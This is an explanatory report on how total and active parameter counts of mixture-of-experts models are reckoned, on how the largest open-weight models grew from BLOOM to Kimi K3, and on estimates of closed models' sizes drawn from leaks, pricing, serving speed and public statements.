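# The size of the largest open-weight AI models compared with closed models

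## How model size is counted: total and active parameters

Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish their models for anyone with enough hardware to download and run. Others keep their models closed, running them on their own or a partner's servers and selling access. Since 2022 the largest downloadable model has grown from 176 billion parameters (BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration) to about 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI). Most developers of closed models do not publish sizes, so any answer to how much larger the biggest closed models are rests partly on estimates.

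The size comparison interests forecasters because it bears on how far open developers trail closed ones. Capability is a more direct measure of that lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four months on an index from the research institute Epoch AI, and at about 4.4 months in Mozilla's own fit to data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Size is better evidence of the hardware a developer could afford than of what its model can do, and open developers need that hardware to keep pace. Size is also easy to misread, because most large models now have two parameter counts, total and active, and the total can be thirty times the active count.

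### Basic terms

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, even if its licence restricts how they can be used. The term is narrower than "open source" because developers of these models usually keep the training data and the full training code private, as ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* points out. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

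A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which relates each token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward layer, which does much of the remaining computation. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single one, and sends each token through only a few of them. According to ByteByteGo, every major open-weight frontier model in 2025 and 2026 is an MoE model.

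Total parameters are all the parameters a model stores. Active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In a dense model, the two counts are equal.

### How a router picks experts

A small component called the router chooses the experts, separately for every token and again in every MoE layer. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the procedure. By the time a token reaches the layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a table of learned parameters, W, and so obtains one score per expert, h(x) = W · x. A function called softmax turns the scores of the N experts into positive shares that add up to one:

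p_i = e^(h_i) / (e^(h_1) + e^(h_2) + … + e^(h_N))

The router keeps the k experts with the largest shares. Each of these experts processes the token, and the layer multiplies each output by that expert's share and adds the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts and their scores for some token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The shares come to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the token goes through experts one and two, and the layer's output is 0.64 times the result from expert one plus 0.24 times the result from expert two. The layer doesn't use experts three and four for this token, but the computer must still hold their parameters because the next token may go through them.

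ByteByteGo explains that a single sentence passes through many different combinations of experts, and that people mostly cannot interpret what each expert specialises in. It therefore warns against picturing one expert for mathematics and another for history. Training needs to spread tokens across the experts, because a router could otherwise send most tokens to the same few experts and leave many of the model's parameters unused. Fedus and colleagues add a penalty that is smallest when all experts receive equal shares of the tokens.

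Two short sums connect this machinery to the sizes that developers publish. Let C stand for the parameters that every token uses, which include the attention layers and, in some designs, a "shared" expert that no token skips. Let e stand for the parameters of one routed expert, added up over all the layers. Then:

total = C + N × e

active = C + k × e

Adding experts raises N and the total parameter count but leaves the active count unchanged. Two models from a South Korean government project come close to a controlled demonstration of this. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 519 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, with 192 routed experts per layer, of which each token uses eight. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 688 billion total parameters for the successor, which has 256 experts per layer and the same 33 billion active parameters. The 64 extra experts per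 layer added 169 billion parameters, or about 2.6 billion each. Eight experts account for about 21 billion of the active parameters, leaving about 12 billion for the parts that every token uses. With these values, unrounded, the sum for the total gives the published 688 billion.

It is easy to leave out the term C. Before Moonshot AI published the details of Kimi K3, DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated its active parameters at 50 billion, which is 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the fraction of the experts that each token uses. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion. By the sums above, roughly half of the parameters a token uses in K3 are outside the routed experts. An outsider who knows only how many experts a closed model has could be wrong about its active count by a similar factor.

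### What each count governs

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory its parameters need, because the hardware has to keep every expert ready. A parameter takes 2 bytes when stored at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so a trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes or half a terabyte. A running model also needs memory for the conversation it is processing. Working out the parameter count from a file's size therefore requires knowing the number format. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C* lists a Google research model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 3.1 terabytes, or about 2 bytes each. Kimi K3 has 4-bit weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. If that format covered every parameter, K3 would fill about 1.4 terabytes, less than half the space of the Google model, despite having nearly twice as many parameters.

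The amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters. Each one is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because after processing the token as in normal use (2 operations), it works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change (about 4 more). Both figures are rules of thumb and leave out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text.

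The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. The table compares a model of that size with a dense model of 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

| | MoE model | Dense model | MoE relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1,000 billion | 405 billion | 2.5 times |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 405 billion | 1/13 |
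| Memory at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 810 GB | 2.5 times |
| Memory at 4 bits | 500 GB | about 200 GB | 2.5 times |
| Operations per token, running | 64 billion | 810 billion | 1/13 |
| Operations per token, training | 192 billion | 2,430 billion | 1/13 |

The MoE model, Kimi K2, therefore has about two and a half times as many total parameters as the dense 405-billion-parameter model, but about a thirteenth as many active ones. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, assuming 6 operations per active parameter per token. Training the dense model on the same text would take about 3.8 × 10^25. A trillion-parameter release is thus weaker evidence of a huge training budget than it sounds.

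An MoE model that needs a thirteenth of the computation can still cost more than a thirteenth as much to run, because chips also spend time fetching parameters from memory, and an MoE model does fewer calculations for each byte fetched. *Efficient Mixture of Experts Models*, a Brown University lecture, describes the number of calculations per byte as lower than a dense model's by "a factor of the sparsity", meaning the fraction of the weights that each token uses. The operator can compensate by processing many tokens together, so that each expert handles more of them each time the chip loads it. A busy commercial service can do this far more easily than someone running the model for one user.

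### Rules for comparing open and closed models

The size gap is the total parameters of the largest closed model divided by the total parameters of the largest open-weight model on the same date. A gap of 3 means the closed model is three times as large, while a gap below 1 would mean the open-weight model is larger.

The date of a comparison matters because open-weight models are growing quickly. Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in July 2026, so comparing a closed model with the wrong year's open model can misstate the size ratio by a factor of almost three. A model counts as open-weight from the day its parameters can be downloaded, which may be later than its announcement.

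One model's total parameter count should be compared with another's total. Dividing a closed model's total by Kimi K2's active count would inflate the gap about thirtyfold, and the opposite mistake would obscure a real gap just as much. Comparing active counts is also fair, but their ratio can differ a good deal from the ratio of totals.

This count includes only released models. Meta, for instance, used a 2-trillion-parameter model called Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models, as ByteByteGo recounts, but did not release Behemoth alongside them. Behemoth was roughly three times the size of the largest open model at the time, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but outsiders could not run it. The same rule excludes models that closed developers run only internally, since outsiders can seldom establish that such models exist, let alone how large they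 are.

Even with these rules, "the largest closed model" can reasonably mean either the largest model that any developer has ever served to customers or the current flagship, the model that a developer now sells as its best. The two may differ, because a very large model is expensive to serve and its developer may replace it with a smaller one that performs as well or better. Suppose a company once offered a model with 6 trillion parameters and now sells one with 2 trillion, while the largest open model has 1 trillion. The largest closed model is then six times the size of the largest open one under the first meaning and twice its size under the second. The largest model ever served is the better guide to what closed developers have been able to build, while the flagship is the better comparison for what customers use today.

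### The Switch-C exception

The size of the largest open model is also ambiguous, and this could overturn the trend. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus and colleagues at Google trained Switch-C, which has 1,571 billion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer but sends each token to only one of those experts. Anyone can download it. Google Research's *Models* page lists the file, and Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, offers a copy under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

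It is less clear when the weights first became available. *OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on a later open MoE model, dates the release to February 2021. The file history at Hugging Face (2022) begins in November 2022, but the June 2022 version of *Switch Transformers* states that all the checkpoints (saved copies of the trained models) are available. June 2022 is therefore the latest plausible date, a month before BLOOM came out.

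If Switch-C counts as an open model, neither BLOOM nor Kimi K2 was ever the largest open model, and the largest size grew by a factor of about 1.8 from 2022 to the release of Kimi K3. Without Switch-C, it grew by a factor of about 16.

Switch-C meets the definition of an open-weight model, but it could be set aside because it was a research experiment in adding parameters with little extra computation. It was trained to fill in missing pieces of text, and Hugging Face cautions that the checkpoints are not "ready-to-use" for practical tasks without further training. Google Research recommends its MoE checkpoints for experimentation. Switch-C also has 143 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, a dense Google model with 11 billion, but does about a seventh of the computation (890 billion operations per text sequence, against 6.3 trillion).

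Fedus and colleagues also trained Switch-XXL, which has 395 billion parameters, far fewer than Switch-C, but does about seven times as much computation per sequence. After the same number of training steps, Switch-XXL was better than Switch-C at predicting missing text.

Meta built a similar model in 2021. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe et al., 2021) describes MoE models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. According to the model card from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, the largest is restricted to research purposes and uses only 30% more computation than a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters. A record of how large usable open models have become should leave out both Switch-C and Meta's model, so the open series starts with BLOOM.

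## The largest downloadable models, from BLOOM to Kimi K3

BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, and nobody released a larger usable model for fourteen months. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which was only 2% bigger. The record has changed hands much faster since then. Elon Musk's company xAI took it with Grok-1 in March 2024, the data company Snowflake with Arctic a month later, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek with DeepSeek-V3 that December. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have traded the record since July 2025.

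Arctic already had 480 billion total parameters when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so Llama did not set a size record, although it often appears in lists of record holders. The table includes it because it is the largest dense model in the series.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training computation (operations) |
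|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 | 176 | 0.37 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 314 | about 79 | not published | unknown |
| Arctic | April 2024 | 480 | 17 | 3.5 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,040 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
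| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | over 32 | over 9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,780 | 104 | not published | unknown |

The computation figures for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come from Epoch AI. The others are calculated at 6 operations per active parameter per token. For Grok-1, xAI disclosed only that a quarter of the parameters are active for any token, which gives about 79 billion active parameters.

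### How fast the record grew

The largest downloadable model grew from 176 billion parameters (BLOOM) to 2,780 billion (Kimi K3), a factor of 15.8. That is about four doublings in the four years between the two releases, or about one a year.

That average depends heavily on where the series starts and ends. Starting from Falcon 180B leaves out the flat first year and shortens the doubling time to about nine months. Stopping at DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three months before K3, lengthens it to about fourteen. The whole record consists of eight releases from six developers, so a single large model can shift the estimate by months, and a forecast that extends the yearly doubling into 2027 rests on very little data.

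### Active parameters and training computation

Active parameters have not grown in the same way. They peaked at 405 billion with Llama 3.1, fell to 37 billion with DeepSeek-V3 and 32 billion with Kimi K2, then rose to 49 billion and later to 104 billion with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has almost sixteen times as many total parameters as BLOOM but uses about 40% fewer to process each token.

Training computation fell along with the number of active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3 and nearly thirteen times as much as Kimi K2, although both have more total parameters. All three models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number of active parameters. Even Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, took about a quarter more computation than Kimi K2, which has nearly six times as many total parameters.

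According to *Read on Kimi-K2* by the blogger jianyuh (2025), Moonshot added parameters this way because its researchers found that adding experts while holding training computation fixed kept lowering the model's error on text held back from training. K2 has 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, but the number active remains eight.

Moonshot's K3 has 2.7 times as many total parameters as K2 and 3.3 times as many active parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, summarises the company's reasons for the increase. Open developers had made quick progress with reinforcement learning and long-running agents, but most of their models had stayed near 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if this continued, open models would converge on one another while the best closed models pulled further ahead.

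### How Kimi K3 reached 2.78 trillion parameters

Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts, and the published dimensions are detailed enough to check this. Moonshot AI's model card lists 93 layers, all but one of which have experts, and 896 experts per layer. Each expert has three tables of parameters, each measuring 3,584 by 3,072, or 33.03 million parameters altogether. The more precise active count of 104.2 billion appears in *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). From these figures:

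all routed experts = 33.03 million × 896 × 92 = 2,723 billion

routed experts used per token = 33.03 million × 16 × 92 = 48.6 billion

everything else = 104.2 billion − 48.6 billion = 55.6 billion

total = 2,723 billion + 55.6 billion = 2,778 billion

The sum agrees with the published 2.78 trillion, and routed experts make up 98% of it. K2 has 384 experts in each of 60 layers, and each expert has about 44 million parameters. K3 has 2.33 times as many experts per layer and 1.53 times as many layers with experts, but each expert is a quarter smaller. Multiplying 2.33 by 1.53 by 0.75 gives the 2.7-fold increase from K2 to K3.

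K3's 896 experts are spread over many chips, so tokens must travel between chips to reach the experts the router picks. K3 sends each token to 16 experts per layer, compared with eight in K2, which would normally double the traffic. Moonshot avoided this with LatentMoE, a technique Nvidia proposed in January 2026. The model compresses each token's representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, then expands their combined result. Tencent Tech, a Chinese news outlet, calculates in an explainer on K3's pre-training (2026) that K2 sends 8 × 7,168 numbers per token in each layer and K3 sends 16 × 3,584, which are both 57,344. Overall traffic still grows because K3 has about 50% more layers than K2.

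Uneven demand also slows training, because the chips holding popular experts take longer and the others have to wait. The kind of penalty Fedus and colleagues used is hard to tune with nearly 900 experts. DeepSeek-V3 instead raises or lowers each expert's score in small fixed steps, but these corrections lag when demand shifts. Moonshot calculates the size of each correction directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

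The changes to attention add few parameters, but they made it practical to train a deeper model on long texts. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. This method keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The summary inevitably loses detail, so the other 24 layers attend to the whole text. K3 accepts up to 1 million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for K2.

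In a deeper network, later layers can also drown out the results of early ones. Moonshot addressed this with Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the results of earlier parts of the network. Giving every layer access to every other would have required too much memory and communication, so the designers grouped the layers into blocks of up to 12 and let layers draw on the output of whole blocks.

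Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that the new architecture, data and training methods together give K3 about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency". In its announcement of the weights, Moonshot AI defines this as roughly 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computation, when computation is used optimally. Researchers usually express such gains as computation saved, which here would mean that K3's approach could match a model built with K2's approach using about 40% of the computation. The figure is the developer's comparison with its own earlier work, and it does not show how much computation K3 took.

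At 16 bits per parameter, K3's weights would fill 5.56 terabytes, or the memory of about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training takes several times more memory, since the system must also store the pending changes to each parameter and the intermediate results. The published version stores its experts at 4 bits per parameter, so it is about a quarter of the 16-bit size.

Moonshot did not publish K3's training token count, the number or type of chips used, or the chip-hours. Tencent Tech supposes that the company had resources similar to DeepSeek's, with access to several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Without the token count, outsiders can only estimate a range for the training computation. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, it would have needed about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. It would have needed about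 61 trillion tokens to equal Llama's figure. K3, the largest open model of 2026, may therefore have taken less computation to train than Meta's 2024 Llama model.

### The record in December 2026

The record size has not changed since July. In October Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on bulk data. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3.

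Other recent models are smaller than K3. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's launch, and the Chinese developer MiniMax has planned a model with 2.7 trillion. Neither would be the largest open-weight model even if its weights were released, though MiniMax's would be within 3% of K3's size.

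Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, would have been the largest downloadable model until K3 arrived if Meta had published its weights in 2025. It has 288 billion active parameters, nearly three times as many as K3.

### What the extra size bought

Despite its size, K3 performs worse overall than the best closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot's launch post. It did beat the other models the company tested. K3.1 Pro then improved on K3 without additional parameters, scoring 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, compared with K3's 55.95%.

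The lag in months depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index, up from three months in its October 2025 analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured a lag of 3.4 months in June on a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both figures predate K3. More recent tests of narrower skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly, in September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities, in October. The top open model in the cyber comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is smaller than K3. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put K3's overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

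Part of the variation comes from the skills tested. K3 ranked first in front-end coding by human preference, ahead of Claude Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform worse than the originals. These lags also usually measure how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, which can make the current gap look small. In yaroslavvb's June comparison, the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine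 points ahead on the same index.

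## Closed models sized from disclosures, prices and speed

OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Google disclosed in April 2022 that PaLM has 540 billion. Both models are dense. Their sizes were among the last that the leading closed developers published. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the size out of the technical report. Outsiders have since relied on leaks, prices, response speeds, and the public remarks of Elon Musk, who often states the sizes of xAI's models.

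### The report that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters

The usual figure for GPT-4 comes from two claims made in 2023. In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said the model had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the AI software library PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. About three weeks later, Patel and Wong (2023) published a fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis and credited it only to "many sources".

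The details were for paying subscribers, but they leaked within a day. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), they gave GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. It had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two experts processing any given token. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a page from a software vendor, adds 55 billion parameters that every token uses. Together these give:

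total = 55 + 16 × 111 = 1,831 billion

active = 55 + 2 × 111 = 277 billion

GPT-4 would therefore use about 15% of its parameters for each token, compared with about 4% for Kimi K3.

Training 277 billion active parameters on the reported 13 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, close to the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates from the training hardware and its running time. This match is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be, because the hardware figures in circulation (about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days) also trace back to SemiAnalysis. Hotz's figure may not be independent either. His 220 billion is close to the 222 billion in two experts of 111 billion each, so both accounts could be versions of the same information.

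The closest thing to outside confirmation of GPT-4's size came from Nvidia in March 2024. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) paraphrases Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* says only that the presentation referred to a "GPT-MoE" of that size, which many people took to be GPT-4. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and could well know, but Huang may also have been repeating a number already widely read in the industry. OpenAI has never confirmed the figure, but it is still the best available, and later estimates of other models have used it as a reference point.

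### From price and speed to size

One of those estimates is in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a December 2024 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter. Ege Erdil (2024) argued from publicly observable information that the best closed models of the day were roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4.

| Model | Output speed per user (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
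|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | not estimated |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion (Erdil) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (Erdil) |

Erdil assumed that an hour on Nvidia's H200 chip was worth $3. He used an internal Epoch model to calculate the lowest cost per token at each output speed for GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it. From this he estimated that OpenAI could serve GPT-4o comfortably above 100 tokens per second, and still make money at $10 per million output tokens, if the model were about an eighth the size of GPT-4.

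A simpler calculation, using Nvidia's specifications for the H200, shows how price and speed limit a model's size. To earn $3 an hour at $10 per million tokens, a chip must produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second. A server with eight chips must produce 667 a second, enough for about seven users at 100 tokens per second each. If OpenAI charged four times its costs, the server would have to handle about 27 users at once at that speed.

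At 100 tokens per second, the server has to produce a token for each user every 10 milliseconds. In that time its eight chips can read about 384 gigabytes from memory. With 27 users, and each token going through two of 16 experts, nearly every expert is used at every step, so the server has to read almost the entire model each time. At 8 bits per parameter, that limits the model to about 384 billion parameters. The practical limit is lower, because the chips also have to read the users' conversations and exchange results with one another. GPT-4 would take up 1.8 terabytes at 8 bits, more than the server's 1.1 terabytes of memory. Even if it fitted, reading it would take almost 50 milliseconds, which allows only about 21 tokens per second.

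Erdil had weaker evidence for his estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 400 billion parameters, which rests mostly on a judgement about Anthropic's profit margin. Sonnet ran at 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. He thought a very well optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and break even. He put Sonnet well below that size because he assumed Anthropic charged a large markup, and because Sonnet's speed barely fell on texts of 100,000 tokens.

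Erdil warned that his GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, putting it anywhere from 100 to 400 billion parameters. Markups and batching are two reasons. An operator can put more users on each server, which makes tokens cheaper but slower, and outsiders see only the combination of price and speed that the company chose. The number format matters just as much. In the simple calculation above, storing parameters at 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the largest possible model, and 16 bits halves it. Faster chips, or software that drafts several tokens at a time, would also allow a larger model at the same speed.

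Erdil's scaled-down versions of GPT-4 kept its proportion of active parameters, which could add a larger error. A model an eighth the size of GPT-4 has about 35 billion active parameters and 229 billion in total. DeepSeek-V3, released two weeks after his article, has 37 billion active parameters but 671 billion in total. If OpenAI had already moved to a similar design, GPT-4o could be about three times as large as Erdil thought while needing similar computation per token.

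Prices from 2024 are also a poor guide to the size of models from 2026. xAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 at $6 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Musk says the model has 1.5 trillion parameters, which would make it more than seven times the size Erdil estimated for GPT-4o, at 60% of GPT-4o's price.

### Why closed models shrank after GPT-4

Erdil pointed out that two much smaller open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion), had already outscored the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. The remaining question was why developers with far more money had also chosen to build small models.

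His main explanation was growing demand. Before ChatGPT, developers tried to reach a given level of ability with as little training computation as possible, which favours large models. Once millions of people were using the models, running them became a major expense. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running, so once a model has processed about three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has taken more computation than training it. For GPT-4, that would be about 39 trillion tokens. Beyond that point, it makes sense to train a smaller model for longer. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which took far more computation to train than Llama 2 70B without being any larger.

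Developers had also revised their view of how to divide training compute between model size and the amount of text. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found that smaller models trained on more text did better. The change is visible in the open series, where BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter and Llama 3.1 405B on almost 39.

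Smaller models also suit reasoning, because a reasoning model may write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, which makes fast generation more valuable. In addition, developers began to use computation to produce high-quality synthetic training text, so a training budget could grow without the model growing.

Erdil also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. But Epoch AI's list of large training runs quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that no larger or more expensive model had any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other reasons could still explain its size.

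### How much memory a server has

Hardware also limits how large a model can practically be. Patel and Wong explained in 2023 why a dense model with a trillion parameters was impractical to serve. The chips must read every parameter from memory for each new token. At 16 bits per parameter and 33 tokens per second, they would have to read about 67 terabytes per second, but a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can read about 27. Patel and Wong put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion parameters.

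An MoE model avoids much of that reading when few people are using it, but all its experts still have to be in memory. Chips in the same server or rack exchange data over very fast links and can work almost as one machine. Spreading a model over several such systems slows it down, so developers have a strong reason to keep it within one. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, compares how much memory these systems have. The last two columns below assume that parameters take up half of that memory, leaving the rest for users' conversations.

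| System | Memory (terabytes) | Parameters at 8 bits (trillions) | Parameters at 4 bits (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia servers with H100, H200 or B200 chips | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Google TPUv6e | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Nesov infers that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the largest flagship models at the time, probably had several trillion parameters, because Google and Anthropic could run them on Google's and Amazon's larger systems. He says OpenAI depended on Nvidia's older servers, so it had to keep its flagships smaller until enough of the new racks were running, which he expected to happen during 2026.

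These limits are not strict, as GPT-4 shows. According to the leaked report, OpenAI ran it on clusters of 128 chips, at three times the cost of running the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. GPT-4 has only about 1.6 times as many active parameters, and the report attributed the extra cost to larger clusters and less efficient use of the chips. A developer can exceed the limit if customers will pay for it. Nesov calls his limits "soft upper bounds" in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. He accepts that operators can spread experts across many systems, but doubts that the very largest models could do this and still respond quickly.

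Hardware memory is better evidence of how large a model a company could serve cheaply than of the size it chose. A developer with a 20-terabyte rack may still prefer a model with 1 trillion parameters.

### The sizes Musk has given for Grok

xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the exception among closed developers because its owner regularly states sizes in public. Musk doesn't say whether he means total or active parameters, but the figures are almost certainly totals, since 3 trillion active parameters would be more than ten times GPT-4's reported count.

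| Model | Parameters, according to Musk | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | released in February and July 2025 |
| v8-small | 0.5 trillion | running Grok on X in spring 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | released in July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | in training in July 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | in beta testing in December 2026 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion announced; a 10-trillion model also in training | unreleased |

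The model behind Grok thus became much smaller before it grew again. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) describes v8-small as the model then handling Grok's everyday traffic on Musk's social network X. V8-small had a sixth of Grok 4's parameters. Memory may be part of the reason, since at 8 bits per parameter, half a trillion parameters fit in a single eight-chip H200 server but 3 trillion do not. In spring 2026, using xAI's last published size as a minimum for its current model would therefore have overestimated that model's size by a factor of six.

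The later models have grown in smaller steps. *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Musk expected the 2-trillion-parameter model to run almost as fast as the 1.5-trillion one. That would make sense if xAI had mainly added experts and left the number of active parameters nearly unchanged, but the company has not published that number for these models. *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), also from IT之家, gives 2.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.8.

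In November 2025, Musk announced Grok 5 as a model with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* gave its launch date as early 2026. In April 2026, Musk said that xAI's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. xAI has released neither. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese report from 7 December, says that Musk has not specified which of the two will become Grok 5 and that xAI has not published Grok 5's final total or active size.

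Musk should know how large his company's finished models are, and he has no obvious reason to understate or overstate their size by much. His stated plans are less reliable. In mid-September he said that Grok 4.8 would finish its initial training that week and move on to reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he announced that step on 10 November and gave a rewrite of the company's software as one reason for the delay. The largest model xAI is known to have served is the 3-trillion-parameter one behind Grok 3 and Grok 4.

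### What Musk said about Claude

Musk's remarks in April 2026 also implied that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet has about 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 5 trillion. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts and does not appear to have confirmed or denied either figure.

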